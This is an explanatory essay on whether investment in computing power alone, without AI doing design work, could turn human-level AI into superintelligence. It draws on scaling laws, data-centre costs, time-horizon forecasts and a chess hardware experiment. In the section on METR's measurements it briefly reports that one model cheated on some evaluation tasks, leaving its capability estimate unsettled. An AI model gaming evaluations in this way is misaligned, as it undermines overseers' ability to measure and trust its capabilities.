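# Can Investment in Computing Power Alone Produce Superintelligence?

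## What does reaching superintelligence by investment alone mean?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI that would outperform large groups of human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In most accounts of how it might arise, AI systems that design better AI systems play the decisive role. ASI might also be reached through investment alone. Companies would keep buying computing power, people would do whatever design work remained, and AI would grow more capable mainly because it had more hardware to learn and run on. Whether that could be enough depends a good deal on how the terms are defined, and researchers use several of them loosely.

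### Compute, training and inference

Engineers measure compute, or computing power, in chips or in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). The largest AI training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, a summary of an international scientific assessment.

AI companies spend compute on both training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting a neural network's parameters, the many numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its outputs. Inference runs the finished model. The two can require very different amounts of compute. DeepMind trained its game-playing program AlphaZero with 5,000 specialised chips generating practice games and 64 newer ones adjusting the network, while the finished program played its matches on 4 chips (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017,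 *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Extra inference compute can give a model longer to think about one problem or run more copies of it at once.

Developers can improve a model by buying more compute or by using methods that reach the same performance with fewer operations. Such methods raise algorithmic efficiency, and physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. It estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as many operations, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms need about a third as much compute as the year before. Spending and better chips together therefore account for nearly a fourfold yearly rise, and research on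 algorithms accounts for the other threefold. Most of the difficulty in defining "investment alone" concerns whether people or AI do that research.

### How high the bar is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. Genewein and colleagues use the term to mean a system about as capable as the median human at most cognitive tasks. Current models already outperform people at many tasks, so the first AGI by this definition would be superhuman in many areas.

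Their standard for ASI is far higher. An ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010, and it would take perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that means more than 200,000 years of skilled work within one year. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with unlimited future technology they could first build an ASI and then give it the problem. The system must also meet this standard in virtually all domains, so AlphaGo, which is superhuman at the board game Go but does nothing else, does not qualify.

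The definition helps the case for investment because it allows an ASI to consist of millions of instances of the same system working in parallel. The comparison is therefore between the 20,000 experts and everything the owner can afford to run. A definition that required each copy to be superintelligent would be much harder to meet through investment. Still, Genewein and colleagues place a system that only matches a human expert at everything somewhere between AGI and ASI.

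### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for expecting superintelligence to come from AI's own design work. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. People would have to build only the first ultraintelligent machine, which he called "the last invention that man need ever make".

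Three years earlier, Good had given money a larger role. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) supposed that engineers might build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably match a human baby, and for a small percentage more they could match the baby Newton. Only then would they educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978, at a cost that Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-maker, transcribes as 10 to the power 8.7, plus or minus one, or about $500 million, with a range of $50 million to $5 billion. The date was wrong by decades, but the order of events is useful. In Good's sketch, spending takes the machine from the lizard's level to Newton's, and the machine's own designs then take it further.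 Reaching superintelligence by investment alone would mean getting there without machines ever taking over the design.

Good's "unquestionably" was too strong even for the route he described. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) frames the issue in terms of returns, meaning how much intelligence an AI gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. If each round yields less than the one before, the process peters out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a condition that could in principle be measured. With human labour and compute held constant, a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency must raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1 percent for progress to keep accelerating on its own. Even when machines do all the research, growth fades if ideas get harder to find faster than better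 AI helps in finding them, or if the chips for experiments run short.

The phrase in that title, recursive self-improvement, usually means that AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more. Cunningham and colleagues note that its use varies, from a technology that contributes to its own progress to one that has fully automated it. Their condition is still a useful contrast, because it holds compute constant to examine what AI's research contribution can do. The investment question instead sets AI's research contribution to zero and lets compute grow.

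### Four routes from AGI to ASI

Recursive improvement is one of four routes that Genewein and colleagues describe. Scaling means continuing to build larger models with more data and more compute, as the field has done for a decade. It is the only route with enough history to fit a forecast to. A paradigm shift would replace today's method, training large neural networks on vast collections of data, with a fundamentally different one. In what they call group agency, many AGI systems would form an organisation more capable than any of its members, much as a research institute can solve problems that a single scholar cannot.

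These routes can run at the same time and reinforce one another, and investment can support more than one of them. It pays for scaling and for group agency, at least in the simple form where the owner starts more copies of a model. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than before, would amount to ASI even if no single one of them got any smarter. But they also regard it as an open question how much identical models gain from working together, which makes that claim less secure. Money can also pay for more researchers and experiments in search of a paradigm shift, but nobody can say when a new paradigm would arrive or what it would cost to run.

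### What counts as AI improving its own design

Leaving out recursive improvement is harder than it looks because it can happen through three mechanisms, according to Genewein and colleagues, who borrow the names from human evolution. In genetic improvement, AI writes better code or blueprints for its successors, including model architectures, training methods and chip designs. In memetic improvement, an AI system produces data, such as proofs, software tools or worked solutions, that it or a later system learns from. In cooperative improvement, agents specialise. Their example is Einstein, who could not have derived general relativity if he had also had to farm, hunt or gather. Agents that divide their labour well free up resources, which support more agents and finer specialisation, so the gains compound.

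Only genetic improvement changes the design itself. AlphaZero is a good test of that distinction because it improved enormously by playing against itself.

AlphaZero's network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move, **p**, along with an estimate *v* of how the game will end. A search procedure uses both to simulate continuations, concentrating on the promising ones, and produces a better set of move probabilities, **π**. The program plays both sides in this way until the game finishes with a result *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to make the following quantity smaller:

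(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The squared term penalises wrong predictions of the game's result. The logarithmic term penalises initial move probabilities that differ from those the search found, and the last term discourages very large parameters. The stronger network plays the next games, so the training data improve as the network does. Starting from random moves and the rules of chess, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of the 100 games in their match. Silver and colleagues used the same architecture and settings for shogi and Go, except for one noise setting, which they scaled to the number of legal moves.

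AlphaZero never altered its architecture, search procedure or learning rule, all of which people at DeepMind had written. Only its parameters changed, because compute kept producing better games to learn from. Genewein and colleagues therefore treat the program as a case of memetic improvement with a fixed "genetic" setup. On that reading, AlphaZero counts as improvement through investment, whether or not board games are good evidence about general intelligence.

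*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, instead counts synthetic data, meaning data that AI generates, as software, so an AI that makes better training data is improving AI. This view has some merit, because a model that invents its own exercises and selects those worth learning from is doing work that a human researcher would otherwise do.

A workable rule is to count machine-made data as a product of compute if people devised the procedure and the model only executes it, as with AlphaZero. A model that devises its own training programme is doing design work. This rule is a stipulation, and some real cases will fit both descriptions. But excluding all machine-made data would come close to making the answer no by definition, because Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality human text will run out later this decade, and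 larger models would then have too little to learn from. The same rule can cover cooperation between copies of a model. Copies that divide up work under an arrangement people have set up are a use of compute, while agents that redesign their own organisation are doing part of the engineering.

### Which feedback loops remain

Forethought divides AI's possible contributions into three loops, according to where they enter the supply chain. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and other non-hardware techniques, and the main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, and factories then need many months to adopt the new designs and produce a stock of chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips, doing everything from mining the raw materials to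 running the factories, and new factories take years to build.

The investment question excludes the software and chip technology loops, because AI does design work in both. It excludes only part of the chip production loop. Investment buys more chips, and a robot that assembles a factory to a human plan does no design work, so both still count. But Forethought's version of the loop also has AI designing better robots, which the question excludes.

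Reaching superintelligence by investment alone can include an economic feedback loop, in which better AI earns more, the earnings buy more compute, and the compute makes AI better, without AI doing any design work. Some writers do not separate this loop from self-improvement. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a runaway AI can advance by rewriting its own software or by buying access to far more hardware, and Good suggested that a machine might improve itself "by becoming larger". It seems cleaner to treat a purchase of hardware as investment, whether a person or an AI makes it.

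Forethought estimates, very roughly, that before reaching physical limits, effective compute could grow by 12 orders of magnitude through software, 6 through chip technology and 5 through chip production using energy captured on Earth. The same limits would apply to human engineers and AI. Excluding AI from the design work would therefore affect how fast effective compute grows more than how far it can grow, unless some of the improvements are beyond human designers altogether.

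An old model gives a feel for the difference in speed. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let *c* stand for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with *c* = 1 at the start, and let *x* stand for the computing power that a dollar buys. Then

dc/dt = R·x and d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Spending at rate *R* adds artificial computer scientists, and the whole community makes computing cheaper. The constant *A* is set so that *x* doubles every four years while *c* stays at 1. With *R* = 0.1, the community becomes infinitely large after about 11 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail near that point, but he thought the community was very likely to grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years. If the artificial scientists are removed from the second equation, so that only people improve the computers, the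 same spending makes the community a little over 4 times its original size after 11 years and a hundred times after about 30. In the model, money and human engineering are therefore enough for hundredfold growth, but it comes about two decades later. The model assumes that computing keeps getting cheaper and that an artificial scientist is worth as much as a human one, so the figures are only illustrative.

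### The strict and broad versions

In the strict version of the question, algorithms stay fixed and money buys only more compute. A company with a human-level system, for example, could spend its whole budget on chips, train larger versions with the same methods and run millions of copies. Better chips are allowed as long as people design them, because they only make compute cheaper.

In the broad version, investment also funds human researchers to improve the algorithms, but AI still does no design work. One past improvement is the sparse mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each input, so models can grow very large while their energy use stays manageable. A similar advance would count in the broad version only if the company's human researchers devised it, and would not count in the strict version whether people or an AI devised it.

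The strict version isolates what compute can do, but it is hypothetical because no leading company plans to freeze its algorithms. The broad version is closer to how the field worked until recently, but it is becoming hypothetical too, now that Cunningham and colleagues report signs of AI speeding up AI research. A yes to the strict version would imply a yes to the broad one, but not the reverse. Later sections answer the two separately.

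## How much capability does more spending buy?

A company buys a data centre, the chips in it perform the operations that train a model, and the trained model can do certain tasks. Forecasters can calculate how many operations a budget buys with ordinary arithmetic. To predict what the trained model will be able to do, they have to rely on patterns that have held for about a decade and that theory does not yet fully explain.

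### From a gigawatt to a training run

The industry measures large AI data centres by the electrical power they draw. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a 1-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion. He bases this on a 200-megawatt training campus costing $8.2 billion, of which $2.2 billion is for the facility, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. At 1 gigawatt, computing equipment would account for about $28 billion of the total.

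That figure may be slightly low. According to the research group Epoch AI, investors lent $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips for Anthropic, and that money covered only the computing systems. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has put the cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion, The Information reports.

Some of the electricity never reaches the chips. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that a campus draws 1.2 watts for every watt its computing equipment uses, with most of the difference going to cooling. At that ratio, a gigawatt campus can power 833 megawatts of equipment. One rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips needs about 142 kilowatts, so the campus can run roughly 5,870 racks, or 420,000 chips.

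Two more numbers turn chips into operations. Nvidia rates each of these chips at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real training runs fall well short of the rated speed, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and 40 percent is a reasonable guess for a large run. The rest is multiplication:

420,000 chips × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second

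4.2 × 10²⁰ × 8.64 million seconds (100 days) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

A 100-day run on the whole campus would therefore use about 36 times 10²⁶ FLOP, a level the largest runs probably passed in 2025. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would nearly double it, and 30 percent utilisation would cut it by a quarter.

After years of construction, each dollar spent on the campus buys about 10 billion useful operations per second. If the equipment lasts five years, the 100-day run uses about 5 percent of its life, so the run's share of the building cost is a little over $2 billion.

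### Ten years of compounding

Spending is only one cause of the growth in effective compute. Small differences between the yearly growth rates that Genewein and colleagues estimate become very large over a decade.

| Source of growth | Per year | Over ten years | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 1.5× | 58× | 17% |
| Larger investment | 2.5× | 9,500× | 38% |
| Physical compute (both of the above) | 3.75× | 550,000× | 55% |
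| Better algorithms | 3× | 59,000× | 45% |
| Effective compute (everything) | 11.25× | 32 billion× | 100% |

The last column compares the factors on a logarithmic scale because they multiply together. At Genewein and colleagues' rounded rate of tenfold a year, the rise over the decade would be ten-billion-fold.

Computing has become roughly 1.5 times cheaper each year for six decades, while the investment and algorithm figures describe only about the last ten years. Investment contributes most of the growth in physical compute, but its growth rate is the hardest of the three to imagine lasting. A 9,500-fold increase on the cost of one $41 billion campus would come to about $390 trillion, more than three times what the world produces in a year. The 550,000-fold figure therefore shows what past rates would produce if they continued, and it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast.

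If spending leveled off, companies would still replace old chips with better ones. But compute would take ten years to rise 58-fold, instead of about three years at the combined rate.

Costs fall much more slowly under the strict version of the investment question, which holds algorithms fixed, than under the broad version, which lets them improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms together cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload by at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual reduction, a job costing $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. If only hardware improved, by 1.5-fold a year, the same job would still cost about $17 million.

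### What more compute does to a model's errors

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts on average. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models of different sizes and found that a simple formula described the loss:

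L(N, D) = L₀ + a/N^p + b/D^q

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. L₀ is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the reducible error, which shrinks as a company adds parameters and data. The original fit gave exponents of p = 0.34 and q = 0.28. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI found problems with that fit and re-estimated the exponents at about 0.35 and 0.37.

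Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. A developer with a fixed amount of compute C therefore has to choose between a larger model and more data, and with the best choice the reducible error falls in proportion to

C^(−pq/(p+q))

The exponent is −0.154 with the original numbers and −0.178 with the refit. Ten times more compute therefore cuts the reducible error by 30 to 34 percent, and 1,000 times more cuts it by 65 to 71 percent.

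The effect looks much smaller on the full loss. Hoffmann and colleagues' largest model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the refit, its estimated loss is about 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor. With 1,000 times more compute, the loss would fall to 1.86.

Whether that is a lot depends on what the remaining error consists of, which the formula doesn't show. Most words in a text are easy to guess. Much of the remaining error plausibly comes from the few hard ones, such as those that give the next step in a proof, and a model that gets those right can do things its predecessor could not. Genewein and colleagues consider it open whether exponential growth in effective compute produces linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or something in between. They also point out that some simple scaling laws have stopped holding outside the range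 in which researchers fitted them.

The formula also shows why buying more chips may not be enough. With the refitted exponents, parameters and data should both grow roughly with the square root of compute, at around 20 tokens per parameter. The 100-day run on a gigawatt campus would need a model of about 5.5 trillion parameters and 110 trillion tokens, nearly 80 times as much data as Chinchilla was trained on. If the extra data did not exist, more compute could shrink only the parameter term. For a model like Chinchilla, the two terms are about the same size, so even unlimited compute could remove only about half of the reducible error.

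Developers have ways around this, including machine-made data and training methods that do not involve predicting text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that gains increasingly come from post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned from its main body of text, and from using more compute when the model answers. More compute in the initial training still helps, but Hoffmann's formula covers only that stage, so it no longer fully accounts for how much capability more spending buys.

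### Where better algorithms come from

The growth accounting treats algorithms as something separate from money. That is convenient, but it is probably wrong in an important way.

Estimates of algorithmic progress mostly measure how much less compute a developer needs to match an old result. The threefold yearly rate comes from image recognition, and is based on the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network. Genewein and colleagues also cite a newer estimate of about sixfold a year, based on many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700. That is about 2.5-fold a year.

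These estimates assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, so a method that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for a large one. This is roughly true for some methods. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson (2025) describes how he and his colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab tested several methods on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They measured each method's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the model would need to reach the same loss without it. Three methods that work at any size (layer normalisation, rotary position embeddings and FlashAttention) together gave a gain of about 3.5.

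The biggest advances help much more at large scale. According to Josephson, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives a gain of 10 to 50 or more at large scale and little at small scale. He guesses that such compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain so far. That figure is somewhat doubtful, because nearly all of it comes from the transformer and its derivatives, and the team relied largely on the literature to decide which methods depend on compute. Their own experiments used one small model and did not cover post-training.

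*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) provides better evidence for the general point by comparing transformers with an older type of network. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage keeps widening. Measurements on small models will therefore show much less algorithmic progress than measurements on large ones.

The 45 percent share for algorithms in the table above therefore includes some growth that spending caused. The transformer was better than its predecessors in 2017, but its advantage became enormous only because companies kept paying for larger models. Large budgets also help researchers find such ideas, because a method that works well only at scale can look useless in a small experiment.

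Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. That seems fair, but Josephson thereby concedes that nobody needs a full training run to discover a good method.

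DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, shows that clever methods can replace some spending. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips. However, Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most useful methods were ones that work best at scale.

### From compute to time horizons

Loss is a poor guide to how useful a model is, so forecasters often measure its time horizon instead. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives the standard definition. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the professionals needed. The 50 percent time horizon is the human working time at which the agent's predicted chance of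 success is 50 percent.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That is how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

From 2019 to 2025, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what the link between the two might be. Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute for the training run, E the compute for experiments and A algorithmic efficiency. Their model starts from two equations:

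Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

In the first equation, the horizon is a smooth but unspecified function of effective training compute. The second is a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate, in which more experimental compute speeds up algorithmic progress by an amount that depends on λ. If β is positive, each further percentage gain is harder to find.

The result follows in four steps, with g standing for a growth rate.

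1. Raising A by 1 percent has the same effect on A·C as raising C by 1 percent. Let γ be the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute, meaning the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when compute rises by 1 percent. Then g_Y = γ(g_C + g_A).

2. Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms grow at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate can hold steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which requires g_A = (λ/β)·g_E. If algorithms fall behind, the fraction rises and they speed up again. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of any such gap closes within months.

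3. Suppose developers divide their research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. Both then grow at the same rate g as the total, and g_Y = γ(1 + λ/β)·g.

4. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. With λ/β fixed, γ must have been steady too, which makes F a power law: Y ∝ (A·C)^γ.

If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves with it.

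These equations assume that AI does no research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out runaway improvement in software, and that their model would stop applying if such improvement began. The assumption is a serious limitation for most forecasting, but it is close to ideal for the broad version of the investment question, which also leaves out AI's help.

The main model also omits human researchers, but an appendix adds them. OpenAI's staff has been growing about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, the horizon's growth rate would fall by about 45 percent instead of 50, so the omission makes little difference.

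Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work. With these values, if algorithms don't improve, 10 times more training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times longer, and 1,000 times more makes it 23 times longer. If experimental compute also grows and researchers use it to find better algorithms, the same increases in compute make the horizon 7.7 times and 450 times longer.

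Combining these elasticities with the growth rates for hardware and investment gives a rough idea of the pace in each version of the question.

| Scenario | Horizon doubles every | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strict version, spending flat | 3.8 years | 6× |
| Strict version, spending up 2.5× a year | 14 months | 400× |
| Broad version, spending flat | 1.9 years | 36× |
| Broad version, spending up 2.5× a year | 7 months | 120,000× |

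The last row reproduces the seven-month doubling that METR observed. The inputs come from several different datasets, so the closeness of the match is partly luck, but it still suggests that compute and human research were enough to account for the progress up to 2025. If algorithms had not improved, progress would have been about half as fast.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

The theory predicts that, among models that share the same algorithms, a plot of the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute will be a straight line, with the same slope for every family of models. Researchers can already test this prediction.

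Whitfill and colleagues tried this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes that the developer trained in nearly the same way. Llama 3.1 models have 8, 70 or 405 billion parameters. For Llama, the team ran METR's own tasks, although less carefully than METR normally does. They inferred the other horizons from the models' scores on existing benchmarks.

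This produced 30 data points across about four orders of magnitude of compute. Once each combination of model family and benchmark was given its own starting level, a single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation.

The points level off at the top, however, and this could matter a great deal. If each extra order of magnitude of compute adds less capability than the one before, investment alone becomes steadily less effective. Whitfill and colleagues suggest that the leveling off comes from how the Llama models were trained. Meta used the same body of text for all three, so the larger models have more parameters but no more data, and Hoffmann's formula predicts diminishing returns in that case. To correct for this, they replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, and the fit improved to 95 percent.

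Even after the correction, a curve that flattens as compute grows fits the data slightly better than a straight line, at 97 percent. With only two families and 30 points, it is hard to say whether the flattening is real, and Whitfill and colleagues do not regard their test as decisive.

The same data give another estimate of algorithmic progress, obtained by subtracting the actual growth in compute from the growth that the rise in time horizons would require. This estimate is about 3.5-fold a year, in line with the usual figures, but its 95 percent interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, which is wide enough to fit almost any view of how fast algorithms are improving.

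A deeper problem is that the historical trends cannot show which way the causation runs, or whether compute was the cause. Between 2019 and 2025, nearly everything in the AI industry grew exponentially, including staff and revenue, and any two exponential trends are proportional to each other. The Llama and Qwen comparison helps because it varies compute while keeping the method nearly constant. It supports the claimed effect of training compute, the γ in the model, but it does not test the other half of the theory, that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress.

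### What a slowdown would cost

Whitfill and colleagues then ask what happens if compute grows more slowly. They use OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which imply growth close to the historical rate until about 2028 and slower growth afterwards. Beyond 2030, they extend the final year's growth rate. They assume throughout that operations per dollar improve at the same rate as from 2018 to 2025.

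On the simple trend, AI would complete month-long software tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2029, but with the slowdown it would reach that level in 2033. The slowdown would delay 80 percent reliability on month-long tasks by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slow period.

If returns to compute flatten, the outlook for investment is worse. The curved version of the model projects a seven-year delay even for week-long tasks, compared with two years in the main version. Whitfill and colleagues treat their main results as a lower bound on the delay if there is any flattening.

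The forecasts are explicitly illustrative and rest on one company's plans, which may change. The more durable lesson is that constant spending, however large, gives only the growth that cheaper chips provide, and keeping capabilities on an exponential path takes exponentially rising budgets.

### What METR has measured since

Time horizons have since grown much faster than the seven-month trend. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest measured horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra expected it to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was already about 12 hours.

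On November 20, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to an account of the results, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon, the length of task that models can complete, now doubles about every 3.6 months. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-5's level, they would have reached a 40-hour week around the start of 2028.

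Taken at face value, the faster pace is hard to explain with a model in which horizons follow compute. Under that model, companies would have had to roughly double the growth rate of compute, from about fourfold a year to about fifteenfold, to double the growth rate of the horizon. OpenAI's projections show no such increase. Something besides the amount of research compute must have contributed, and the obvious candidates are better post-training, more compute at inference and AI's own help with research. The first two could still count as investment if people did the design work, but AI's help with research could not.

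This changes the forecast but does not refute the claim that slower compute growth would slow progress, because compute growth has not slowed yet. At the current pace, the two doublings needed to go from week-long tasks to month-long ones would take about seven months. Models would reach month-long tasks in 2027, before the projected slowdown begins, and the long delays would apply to more distant goals.

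METR warns that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used until the autumn, and only 5 of that suite's 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In June 2026, METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The new suite contains longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

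The growth rate of METR's time horizons appears more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to include failed human attempts and uncertainty about how long humans take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

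Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor may also not always represent the same gain in ability, as a power law would suggest it does. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases, and models will have seemed to improve unusually fast as their horizons passed through the 2 to 30 minute range. This cannot explain the acceleration in 2026, though, which happened at horizons well above 30 minutes, where Fithian finds that difficulty rises fairly regularly with the logarithm of human time.

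The bigger problem is that METR's main tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Kinniment and colleagues added some tasks that require judgment, such as designing an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. Faisal reports that METR judged none of the models' designs good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5's came close.

Work inside AI companies shows a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data that OpenAI and Google have released about their staff's use of AI with horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's results. At 80 percent reliability, the horizon on real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam is a commentator arguing for a position, and everyday office work differs from METR's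 tasks in many ways besides difficulty. But OpenAI itself has reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At the rates in the table above, closing it would take about three years in the broad version and six in the strict one if spending keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. These estimates assume that performance on real work improves as fast as performance on the benchmark, but Naam finds that the gap has roughly tripled since June.

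## Would enough compute turn human-level AI into superintelligence?

A company with an AI system that does most cognitive work about as well as a typical person could add more hardware without improving the system's algorithms. It could use the hardware to train a larger version, let the system reason longer about each problem, or run more copies. Each use has different requirements for exceeding human level, so evidence that one would work may be only weak evidence that the others would.

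### Three uses of compute

A larger model can learn more from its training, and its output becomes superhuman if that training contains something people have not worked out. Human-written text could meet this condition, because a model reads far more than any person could and may find connections between fields that no single author knows. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) is a debate between an invented believer in scaling and an invented sceptic, and even the sceptic grants that models predict text better than people do. But predicting what people write is different from outdoing them. A larger model has a clearer way past human level when its training rewards results, such as a won game or a working program.

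Longer reasoning helps most when the system can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A system that solves a problem once in 100 tries on average has a 99 percent chance of solving it at least once in 500. But only about five of the 500 answers would be correct, and the system would need a way to identify them. If it has no chance of solving the problem on any try, extra attempts don't help. Genewein and colleagues find that the performance of current models levels off fairly quickly as they get more compute for reasoning, and conclude that using compute this way would not be enough on its own to turn an AGI into an ASI.

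Running more copies of a human-level AI adds labour without making any copy smarter. The group becomes superhuman if someone can divide a problem into parts that a human-level worker can do, and then combine the results.

### What hardware did for a fixed chess program

Chess has the longest record of what happens when only the hardware changes. Its Elo ratings turn the gap between two players, d, into the share of points that the stronger one should expect to score:

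expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 percent, and a lead of 400 means 91 percent.

*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) describes an experiment with Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs that did not use neural networks. The experimenter limited how many positions the program could examine, ran 10,000 simulated matches against slower versions of itself and against older programs, and matched the results to the speeds of historical computers. At 68 million instructions per second, about the speed of a 1994 desktop computer, Stockfish 8 played at Garry Kasparov's level, a rating of 2850. On 2019 hardware, which was about 1,500 times faster, its rating was about 3400.

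This is a small-scale example of the strict version of the investment question. Better hardware alone took an unchanged program from the world champion's level to one at which he could expect to score 4 percent against it. At the growth rates in the previous section, a 1,500-fold increase in compute takes five and a half years if spending keeps rising, or 18 years if companies rely on cheaper chips alone.

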